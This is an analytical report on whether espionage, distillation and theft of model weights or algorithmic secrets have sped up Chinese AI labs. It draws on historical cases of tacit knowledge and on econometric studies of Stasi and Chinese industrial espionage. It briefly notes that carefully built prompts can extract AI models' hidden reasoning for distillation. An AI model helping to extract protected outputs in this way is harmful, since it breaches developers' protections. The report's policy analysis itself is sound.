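# Has espionage materially accelerated rival states' AI progress?

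## What the question asks, and how AI knowledge crosses borders

The most capable AI models come from a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are some months behind. People disagree about how much theft has helped the Chinese companies stay this close. In September 2026 US federal agencies alleged that Chinese firms had committed "industrial-scale" theft of trade secrets to save money and get to market faster, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, argues that without theft China's developers would have fallen irrecoverably behind. Others think they would be about where they are now. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026),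 a developer at the AI company Zyphra argues that cutting Chinese labs off from American models would not massively hamper them. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, called Chinese AI scientists genuinely innovative and warned against making policy as if their advances came from theft alone.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Mahmood's statement that America's lead "might be far larger than seven months" is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The Zyphra developer is responding to similar claims. Espionage, by contrast, is the covert acquisition of non-public information, such as code, documents or research secrets, by or for a foreign state or firm. Anyone who counts distillation as theft will attribute more of China's progress to theft than someone who counts only break-ins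 and moles.

### How a language model is made, and what a thief could take

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets the weights and requires compute, the computing power that labs use to train, test and run models. Most of the compute goes to work that the public never sees. Before the run that produces a named model, staff test changes to the design, data and training procedure at small scale, and keep the ones that still help at larger scale. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They estimated 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, with wide error bars.

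A rival who knew in advance which experiments would succeed could in principle avoid most of that spending. Z.ai and MiniMax evidently could not avoid all of it, since they too spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs. The most useful thing to steal at this stage is therefore an algorithmic secret, an unpublished method or finding that lets a lab get more capability from the same compute. Toner says such a secret can be a few sentences long, perhaps one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as reported in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. These secrets are also hard to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, points out that they exist in code, documentation,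 chat messages and people's heads all at once.

The lab also needs data: trillions of words of internet text, examples written by experts, and rankings of better and worse answers. Thieves can copy datasets like any other file. Toner reports that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American labs.

The next step is the main training run, or pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text and picks up facts and patterns. The run produces a file of weights, which Toner puts at several terabytes for today's leading models. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model and build on it without the team, months or money that went into making it. Labs therefore guard the weights of their frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, more closely than anything else.

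Post-training turns the text predictor into something that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), divides the relevant part into two steps. The model first imitates high-quality solutions, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks, gets a score and improves. According to the Zyphra developer, the usual bottleneck in reinforcement learning is the supply of varied tasks and of automatic graders that the model cannot fool. The tasks and graders would therefore be worth stealing, along with the recipe for combining them.

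Finally, the company deploys the model, typically by selling access over the internet. Customers send text and get text back without access to the weights, but they can save the answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. In the original version, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, a student model learned to match the teacher model's probabilities for every possible output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that paid access does not expose enough information for that, so developers today use someone else's model to generate training data. They still have to train a model themselves.

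### The routes, and which of them are lawful

Most of the knowledge at issue crosses borders by seven routes. The first three in the table are espionage when a foreign state or firm is behind them.

| Route | What travels | Covert? | Standing under US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A finished model | Yes | Trade-secret theft |
| Theft of code and documents | Methods, data, chip and system designs | Yes | Trade-secret theft |
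| Insiders passing on algorithmic secrets | Single findings, recipes, failed experiments | Yes | Trade-secret theft, if the insider owes a duty of secrecy |
| Distillation | A model's answers | Often, through false accounts | Usually a breach of contract; the rest is unsettled |
| Published papers | Methods and results | No | Lawful |
| Open-weight models | Weights that the developer has published for anyone to download | No | Lawful within the licence |
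| People changing jobs | Skill and experience | No | Lawful, unless they bring trade secrets along |

The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Improper means of getting it include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are expressly proper, so a rival that studies a product and works out how it was built has not stolen a trade secret.

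Distillation fits these categories badly. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that a court would be unlikely to treat a model's ordinary answers as secret, because anyone with an account can get them, though a distiller who uses false identities to get around a ban may violate the computer-fraud statute. Some legal scholars disagree about trade secrets, and courts have not explicitly decided, the lawyer Sarah Tishler told the New York Times (reprinted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). The White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepts "legitimate" distillation but condemns the "large-scale, covert" kind (quoted in Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The borderline case is the step-by-step reasoning that models produce before answering. Many American companies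 keep it non-public, but CNAS says that carefully built prompts can still extract it. Sokhansanj concedes that the law might apply differently if distillers were getting this reasoning in full, but sees no evidence that they are.

Job changes also blur the boundary between legitimate transfer and espionage. A researcher who moves takes along tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but that documents and code do not record, and nobody can make her leave it behind. She may also remember a specific unpublished result. If she passes it on, the same disclosure may be ordinary career movement or espionage, depending on what she promised and who induced her to break the promise.

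Lawful routes probably carry more AI knowledge across borders than illegal ones. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) surveyed the channels through which China acquires AI know-how, including joint research, company purchases, talent programmes and professional associations, and judged that the main ones are not illegal. They used the term "extralegal" for transfers whose legality cannot be known because outsiders cannot inspect them. Their survey predates the contest over large language models, and it drew on Chinese sources such as policy documents and online postings, which would show open programmes far better than secret operations. It therefore shows that the open channels are large but leaves the size of the covert ones uncertain.

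News that something is possible also crosses borders, and no security department can stop it. The US Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136. Defenses* observes that once an invention is in public use, competitors know that a solution exists and may try harder to find it themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, citing the several labs that built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. American officials had a similar debate in the late 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the atomic bomb project, worried most about advanced technical secrets, while his opponents, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, stressed how much time a rival saves by knowing the general outline.

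### Measuring acceleration

The quantity in dispute is a difference between two dates:

acceleration = date a rival would have reached a capability without espionage − date it did reach it

Suppose a hypothetical lab wants to match something a leading lab has just demonstrated. Twelve approaches look plausible, only one works, and the lab has enough compute to test one a month. If it tests them in random order, it will find the right one after 6.5 months on average. It then needs a training run, which could reasonably take three months (the figure Epoch AI also uses), so it will match the leading lab after 9.5 months on average.

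Suppose spies bring the trailing lab ten terabytes of the leader's files. Most of the code is for chips the lab does not own, and the rest covers methods it already has. The files save its engineers two weeks of programming, so the lab arrives half a month sooner. Now suppose the spies bring no files, but an employee of the leading lab lets slip over dinner which approach worked. The trailing lab spends one month confirming it and three months training, and arrives at month 4, which is 5.5 months sooner than it would have without the remark.

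The value of that sentence depends on what the lab could have learned without it. If the leader publishes the method after two months, the lab would have confirmed the right approach by month 2.75 on average without a spy, so the sentence saves 1.75 months. If the lab has enough compute to test all twelve approaches at once, it finds the answer in a month anyway, and the sentence saves it money but no time.

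Nobody can observe when a rival state would have reached an AI capability without espionage. The observable quantity is the frontier lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a leading American model and its appearing in a rival state's model. A short lag could come from either a country that steals a great deal and is slow on its own or one that steals nothing and is quick.

### What would count as material

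A few weeks would hardly matter outside a company's marketing department. Months are harder to judge, but a thought experiment offers a rough guide. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job inside a frontier AI company. Their median guess was 2.5 months, and AI company staff they asked gave similar answers. This is a guess about what helps a safety researcher, which may not be what helps a rival's engineers. The post also points out that two months contain more progress when the field moves faster.

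Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that theft of algorithmic insights could compress years of progress. They also say that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret that halves a lab's compute needs is worth about eight months of the whole field's ordinary progress. To gain years, a thief would need several such secrets, all still unknown in its own country.

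Under the most demanding standard, espionage would have to determine whether a country can compete at all. Epoch AI describes many Chinese labs as having roughly a tenth of the American leaders' compute. Closing that gap through algorithms alone would take about 27 months of progress at the rate just given. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) give some reason to doubt that secrets can close such a gap. Across 809 models, they found that training compute explained 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. But their method separates each developer's own advantages from progress that all developers share, so a secret that had already leaked everywhere would count as shared progress.

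Studies of espionage in older industries use another unit, total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. TFP is a common measure of technology, but a gain in TFP does not convert neatly into months.

### From access to a changed outcome

People who say that China "stole" its way to the frontier may be making any of four claims:

1. Spies have access to American labs.
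2. They took something.
3. A rival used what they took.
4. The rival got somewhere sooner than it otherwise would have.

Mahmood repeats a joke among American researchers that their own company is "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies probably see everything it does. If the joke is accurate, it supports the claim that spies have access to the company's work. Toner cites an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took proprietary information, which is evidence of theft. She doesn't name the intruder or any model that benefited from the information.

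Use is harder to show. When Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken, the judge dismissed the case, in part because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received or incorporated them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* adds that proving use would perhaps have been the harder problem had the case continued. Both companies were American and answered to the same court. Use also depends on the thief's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge, so a lab that lacks this capacity can hold stolen files and gain nothing from them.

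Uncertainty compounds across the four claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the one before, the chance that all four held would be only 41%. But that figure applies to a single theft, and intelligence services attempt more than one. If twenty independent operations each had a 10% chance of changing the outcome, the chance that at least one did would be 88%.

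## Theory: what stolen information can and cannot do for the thief

Sceptics about espionage usually accept that spies take a great deal. They doubt that the thief can do much with it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Making an advanced technology work takes tacit knowledge as well as documents.
2. People pick up tacit knowledge by working with others who have it. It does not travel in files.
3. A thief who has only the files must therefore recreate the missing know-how.
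4. That takes much of the skill, equipment and time that the original work took.
5. So stolen files mainly help those who could nearly have done the work themselves.

The evidence comes mostly from lasers, nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft. It is good evidence that tacit knowledge exists and matters, but much weaker evidence about how much time a thief saves.

### Lasers that would not work

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. He interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. Several people had tried to build one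 from written sources alone, including internal reports, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it.

Builders had trouble partly because they did not know which details mattered. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Builders could also be too careful. One laboratory gave up on electrodes that it believed needed very precise machining, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

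These findings still leave a spy ways to get the missing knowledge. Some of it was merely secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and a spy could collect some of what the scientists held back. The point about the wire is also easy to explain once somebody has noticed it. The method that worked was talking to people, and an intelligence service can do that by recruiting an insider. But it has to recruit someone who has built the device. Collins twice heard of attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

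Even leading scientists can lose years because they lack tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reported that Western scientists first managed to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire in 1999, about twenty years after the original. He attributed at least part of the delay to a lack of tacit knowledge.

### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, looked for the same effect in nuclear weapons development, a much larger project than building a laboratory laser. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories and compared the bomb programmes of several countries. The study also appears as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

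In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments. Much of the difficulty lay in practical tasks, such as casting large blocks of explosive evenly and detonating them at the same instant.

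Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to spare Britain the same work. The British project still took five years and ended with a different design. None of the returning scientists knew, for example, how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve.

We can infer from these durations that copying was hard, but not how long each country would have needed without the secrets. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had devastated, and blueprints could not help much with that. Britain's bomb project struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that Fuchs's material and an official American history made the Soviet team confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. So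 the fourth step of the sceptical argument is partly right, since the Soviet team still repeated most of the work.

The first test of every foreign programme that MacKenzie and Spinardi examined seems to have succeeded, which they count as evidence against a strong version of their view. They also concede that a country can get relevant tacit knowledge from related fields, such as civilian nuclear power. This matters a lot for AI, because a Chinese lab that trains its own large models from published methods acquires much of the know-how it would need to exploit a stolen model.

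### Why some thieves can use what others cannot

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to benefit from outside knowledge, depends largely on what it already knows. They were writing about companies that learn from one another, mostly by lawful means. They support their claim with psychological research in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

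On this view, a company's own research yields new findings and also makes the company better at using other people's. A company cannot gain this ability just by hiring, because newcomers take a long time to learn its routines and needs. If it stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may never again be able to use new information from that field, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout".

Their model also implies that a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is harder to learn, and makes no difference to how much the firm can absorb when that knowledge needs no special expertise. Whether a thief needs expertise therefore depends on what it has stolen.

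Copying weapons seems to take more skill than it once did. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare two attempts at imitation a century apart. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. China has found it much harder to match American stealth fighters, even with stolen material to work from. In a passage quoted in The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), Gilli and Gilli write that Chinese hackers got into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed some fifty terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs.

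Gilli and Gilli argue that the complexity of modern weapons makes stolen designs hard to use. In War on the Rocks, they explain that a very small flaw can cause a modern weapon system to fail or leave an aircraft open to enemy countermeasures. Design files also don't give the thief the industrial base needed to build the weapon. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point to China's weakness in jet engines, where a failure rate of 0.1 percent is too high for a fighter with a single engine.

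China did build a stealth fighter, the J-20, and the stolen files may still have saved it years.

### Weights, code and ideas

The aircraft case also differs from AI in that a thief with a blueprint still has to manufacture the fighter, while some of what an AI lab owns works as soon as someone copies it.

| Stolen object | How it can travel | Skill needed to use it | When its value runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
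| Model weights | A file of several terabytes | Little, given suitable chips | When the thief's own models, or free ones, are as good |
| Code base | Files | A lot, and more if the thief has different chips | When the thief has written its own equivalent |
| Algorithmic secret | A document or a conversation | Enough to test the method and fit it to the thief's own system | When somebody publishes or rediscovers it |

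Model weights are about as far from tacit knowledge as a technology can get. Copies of a weights file are identical and perform the same in Beijing as in San Francisco, whereas two nuclear weapons built to the same design can differ because materials and workers change. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, copying the file would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access.

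The advantage does not last, however. A lab that is seven months behind and steals today's best model gets something it would have matched in about seven months anyway. The stolen file also leaves out the training data, the failed experiments and the recipe, so it gives limited help with the next model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 without the recipe "doesn't do that much" for China.

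Aschenbrenner thought this would change. A model that can do AI research can help build its successor, and his worst case is a rival that steals such a model and immediately sets many copies to work. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the speed-up from using AI in AI research was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. Having the weights also lets the thief compute the full output probabilities that the original form of distillation requires. Stolen weights can therefore give the thief some help in building a successor, and more as models take over more of the research.

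Code is as easy to copy as weights but much harder to use. A leading lab writes its training code for its own chips, the network connecting them, and its in-house programs for storing data and restarting failed jobs. A thief with other chips has to rewrite much of it. Without the original data and engineers, the thief may also be unable to tell which settings are vital and which are left over from earlier work. Weapons laboratories had a similar problem with their own documents. Production workers had to learn how to "bridge the gaps in specifications", according to a source quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi.

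Stolen code is easier to test than a stolen bomb design. An engineer can run part of the code, see it fail and try again within minutes, and AI coding tools make this faster still. Adapting stolen code therefore mainly takes labour. But a lab that already trains large models has working code of its own, so theft saves it only the labour of improving that code.

### What an algorithmic secret is worth

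The sceptical argument is weakest on algorithmic secrets, because they can be both short and valuable. Aschenbrenner gives an example from the nuclear race. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The project there turned to heavy water instead, a choice that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. If he is right, Fermi's result would have been more useful to Germany than most blueprints, and a spy could have passed it on in a sentence.

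Aschenbrenner also estimated that American labs' secrets, if the labs could keep them, would be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He put algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, which means that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times as much compute and a four-year lead a hundred times. He expected American labs' unpublished advances to accumulate because the labs had largely stopped publishing their methods. By comparison, he guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' compute costs perhaps threefold.

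He also thought many of these secrets were easy to pass on. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, and he believed many AI secrets were similar.

The weak point in this estimate is the length of the lead. A tenfold gain requires a thief that would otherwise have needed two years to find the methods. If it would have needed only seven months, stealing all of them today is worth a factor of about two:

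10^(0.5 × 7/12) ≈ 2

Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because the secrets have already leaked. In 2024 he predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that without the leaks a few of those labs would be far ahead. Chinese labs have stayed close, which is as consistent with independent discovery as with his prediction.

Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, however they are copied. Some methods save more compute the larger the training run, so a secret may help OpenAI more than it would help a lab with a tenth of its computers. Methods also flow in both directions, since American labs can read what DeepSeek publishes. And outsiders can sometimes rebuild a method quickly without stealing anything. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's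 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Epoch AI presents its view as a judgement based on thin evidence. It is a good reason to doubt the hundredfold figure, but a secret that cut compute needs by a factor of two or three could still matter a great deal to a lab short of chips.

A thief who hears about a method still has to get it to work. Aschenbrenner himself separates the basic idea behind a breakthrough, which many employees know, from the key implementation details, which he thinks only dozens need to know. Collins's laser builders had the basic idea but lacked the details. A recruited insider who has done the work could supply both and answer questions when something went wrong. But someone on the receiving side has to know what to ask. In the trading example, that person already works for a competing firm.

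### Which thief gains most

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a rival already has a share *s* of the leader's know-how. Theft can add only the part that it lacks, 1 − *s*. It can use only a fraction of that part, and the fraction rises with what it already knows. Let the fraction be *s* to the power *n*, where *n* is higher for material that is harder to use. Then:

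gain = *s*ⁿ × (1 − *s*)

The gain is largest when *s* = *n*/(*n* + 1). If anyone can use the material, *n* is 0, and the rival that knows least gains most. Stolen weights come closest to this case, if the thief has the chips to run them. If *n* is 1, the thief that gains most already has half of the know-how, and theft gives it another quarter. If *n* is 4, that thief already has 80 percent, and theft gives it only another 8 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general tendency. When stolen material is harder to use, the thief that gains most is closer to the frontier and gains less.

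If code and ideas are hard to use, stealing them should help strong competitors more than weak ones. That would fit the case of East Germany, where espionage helped most in the sectors whose technology was closest to West Germany's. It might also help explain why Russia and North Korea have no leading AI lab despite their capable spy services.

Chinese researchers are very good, as people who doubt that theft mattered often point out. But a lab needs good researchers to make use of stolen code and ideas, so their skill is no evidence that the lab stole nothing. Their skill does limit the time that theft could have saved, because good researchers would have found more of the same things on their own, and sooner, than weaker ones would.

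## Statistical studies of what state industrial espionage yields

To measure what a state gained from industrial espionage, a researcher needs a record of what it stole and comparable figures on how its industries did afterwards. Spy services rarely leave a record of what they stole, but East Germany's did. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used its records to estimate that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity (TFP) would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

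### What the Stasi collected

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept an electronic index of the scientific and technical material that its informants in the West sent home. The index survived the fall of the regime by luck. In a working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) counted 189,725 items in it from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344.

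East German companies could ask state intelligence for specific material. In November 1986 the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, which East Germany was trying to produce. Informants delivered related technology in 1988.

Stasi staff tagged each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy". Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industries. An item counted once towards each industry that its keywords matched. In the published article's online appendix, they give the example of a report whose tags include optoelectronics, chemistry and crystal growing, which counts once for electronics and once for chemicals. They excluded the roughly 19 percent of items that matched no industry. Of the 151,627 that remained, two thirds concerned computers, office machines and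 electronics.

The productivity figures come from Gerhard Heske, who compiled them for both Germanies, largely from confidential East German records. Officials usually manipulated statistics when publishing them, so these internal records are more trustworthy than the published ones.

### The regression

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether an industry's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more after a period of heavy spying than after a quiet one. With the coefficients from the published appendix, their main equation is:

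change in gap over the next three years = −0.052 × espionage − 0.038 × patent difference − 0.564 × current gap + industry effect + year effect

The gap is the natural logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP. Espionage is the number of reports received over the previous three years per million euros of the industry's East German output. The patent difference compares the two countries' patent applications, also per million euros, as a proxy for their own research. The industry effect controls for lasting differences between industries, and the year effect controls for shocks that affected all industries in the same year.

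Suppose an East German industry produces €1 billion a year and its West German counterpart is three times as productive. Over three years, informants send 1,400 more reports about the East German industry than they otherwise would have. That is 1.4 more per million euros of annual output, or one standard deviation in the data. The log productivity gap then shrinks by 0.052 × 1.4 = 0.073 over the next three years, and the West German industry ends up about 2.8 times as productive instead of three times.

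### Could something else explain the result?

Heavy spying could coincide with a narrowing gap without causing it. If planners sent informants into industries that were about to catch up anyway, the regression would overstate the effect of espionage. It could also understate the effect, because when West German firms invent a lot, there is more to steal just as the gap widens.

The usual remedy is an instrument, a source of variation in spying that is unrelated to an industry's prospects. Glitz and Meyersson used two. The first relies on informants who were already active in 1970, because planners had placed them before they could know how industries would later develop. The second relies on informants who stopped reporting. Glitz and Meyersson suppose that many stopped because they retired or lost their jobs. Both instruments give a larger effect than the main estimate.

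| Version of the estimate | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.052 | 0.01 |
| Using informants already active in 1970 | −0.072 | 0.15 |
| Using informants who stopped reporting | −0.120 | 0.15 |
| One-year periods | −0.032 | 0.11 |
| Five-year periods | −0.034 | 0.30 |
| Reports divided by output three years earlier | −0.041 | 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if espionage had no effect. These p-values come from a method suited to data with few industries. The instrumental-variable estimates provide no evidence that the main estimate is too high, but they are too imprecise to confirm it on their own.

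A placebo test is more reassuring. Stasi reports should not have helped other developed countries, such as France or Japan, and across 18 of them, heavy East German spying on an industry did not predict that the country's industry would gain on West Germany's.

The result depends on how espionage is measured. When Glitz and Meyersson divided the number of reports by the number of workers instead of by output, or used the raw number, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Dividing by output may be flawed because a bad year raises the number of reports per euro just before the industry recovers. The estimate holds when they divide by output from three years earlier, so this flaw probably does not explain the result. Espionage very likely helped East German industry, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the 13.3 percent figure suggests.

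### How much East Germany gained

To estimate the total effect, Glitz and Meyersson set espionage to zero in their model and projected productivity forward. The 2017 version of their paper estimated a much smaller effect than the published one. It put the productivity gap between West and East Germany at 189 percent in 1989 and reported that the gap would have been "6.3 percentage points larger" without espionage. The underlying change is 0.061 in the logarithm, so the ratio of West to East German productivity would have been 6.3 percent higher. That makes East Germany's relative productivity about 6 percent lower without espionage, compared with 13.3 percent lower in the published version.

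The main coefficient hardly changed between the two versions, from −0.049 to −0.052. A rough calculation suggests where the difference comes from. The coefficient on the current gap means that 56 percent of any gain fades within three years, because industries that are further behind catch up faster. A steady flow of reports therefore raises productivity to a certain level and then only keeps it there. With the average flow of 1.52 reports per million euros, that level is:

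0.052 × 1.52 / 0.564 ≈ 0.14

This corresponds to a loss of about 13 percent without espionage, very close to the published figure. The 2017 simulation instead used the effect on East German growth alone, which was 0.027, and allowed for the research East Germany would have done in place of spying. Both approaches are defensible, but one gives an effect twice as large as the other.

East German TFP grew by about 1.3 percent a year, averaged over the 16 industries. As a crude conversion, the published estimate equals about eleven years of growth at that pace, and the 2017 estimate about five. Because growth was so slow, a modest gain in productivity equals many years of it.

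The Stasi's espionage was also cheap compared with its estimated benefit, which was €4.6 billion for 1988 alone in the 2017 version. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch said its annual operational budget was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks.

In electronics, the spies' main target, West Germany's lead still grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989. In the 2017 simulation, the lead without espionage reaches 562 percent, which would mean that spying prevented most of the increase that would otherwise have occurred. But the simulation applies an average effect to every industry, and the evidence that espionage helped at all is weakest for the industries furthest behind, which included electronics.

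### Which reports and which industries mattered

From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received. Only 2.8 percent of the graded items got the top mark, "very valuable", but these accounted for most of the measured benefit. In the 2017 version, one more top-graded report per million euros narrowed the gap about 70 times as much as one more report of any kind. Reports graded "average" or "valuable", the great majority, had no detectable effect. Oddly, low-value reports seemed to help somewhat, so the grades are a noisy guide. The published article still keeps the conclusion that relatively few high-quality items drove the gains.

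Espionage also did more per report in industries closer to the West German level:

| Distance from West German productivity | Effect of one more report per million euros |
|---|---|
| Closest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Furthest quarter | −0.032 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who were nearly as good as their West German counterparts could do more with what they received. That may be right, but the industries at the top of this table, with the smallest average gaps, are surprising: power and water supply, coking and petroleum, mining, and food and tobacco. These four also received the fewest reports for their size. If the first few reports about an industry are more useful than later ones, the same pattern would appear even if closeness to the frontier made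 no difference. The table therefore gives only moderate support to the idea that strong competitors gain the most from espionage.

Espionage also displaced domestic research. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports lowered East German patent applications over the next three years by about half their average level, while West German patenting did not change. In the 2017 simulation, this displacement cancelled roughly a quarter of what espionage would otherwise have added. The Stasi itself counted East Germany's avoided research spending as a saving.

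### What American victims lost

Later work has mostly studied the victims. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, compiled 164 publicly known cases of attempted economic espionage against American firms. They attributed 129 of these to China, and semiconductors were the most frequent target. They compared the targeted firms with others in the same industries, before and after the theft began. The victims' revenue fell by about 40 percent within five years relative to the comparison firms. Their spending on research and development fell by a similar amount, though more gradually, and the estimate is noisier.

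Kao and Tadepalli used the 38 failed attempts as a check. In one, a technical director at the paint company Valspar copied trade secrets to a thumb drive before leaving for a competitor in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. If thieves just tended to choose firms that were about to decline, the targets of failed attempts should have declined too, but they did not. The comparison is imperfect, as Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge, because firms with poor security might both lose secrets and do badly for other reasons.

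Forty percent is still a very large effect for what was often a single theft. The sample contains only detected and publicized cases, which were probably more serious than most. Kao and Tadepalli cite two 2024 studies, by Curti and colleagues and by Michaelides and colleagues, that used even fewer cases. These studies too looked at the victims, one at their innovation and the other at their market value.

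Kao and Tadepalli wanted to measure what the thieves gained, but only 27 of their cases involved a publicly traded suspect company. Others involved start-ups, universities or government agencies, so they used exports instead. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 40 percent over ten years. Chinese exports in those sectors fell at first and then recovered, while Chinese exports rose in sectors where the espionage had failed. Taken literally, this means successful theft hurt Chinese exporters, which is hard to believe. Chinese firms may have used the stolen technology to replace imports at home, which export figures would not show.

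### Why the victim's loss is not the thief's gain

Public debate about industrial espionage usually relies on estimates of the victims' annual losses. Glitz and Meyersson quote figures of about $19 billion for the United States and €11.8 billion for Germany, both from the low end of a wide range. Even if accurate, such figures do not show how far the theft advanced those who received the stolen information.

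Unlike stolen cash, stolen information stays with the victim. East Germany gained measurably from its spying, but Glitz and Meyersson found no effect on West German productivity growth. The two economies hardly competed for customers, so West German firms lost little when East German ones improved. Kao and Tadepalli, by contrast, found heavy losses for the victims and no visible gain in Chinese exports.

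Espionage can also cause a large loss without transferring any technology. In one of Kao and Tadepalli's cases, a manager gave the pricing strategy of Orbit, an American sprinkler maker, to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. Orbit lost business, but the competitor learned nothing about making better sprinklers.

Even when the thief does get technology, the victim's loss depends on the profits it would have made by keeping the secret, while the thief's gain depends on how long it would have taken to get the same knowledge another way. If a lab spends $500 million developing a method that a rival would have found on its own two months later, stealing it saves the rival only two months.

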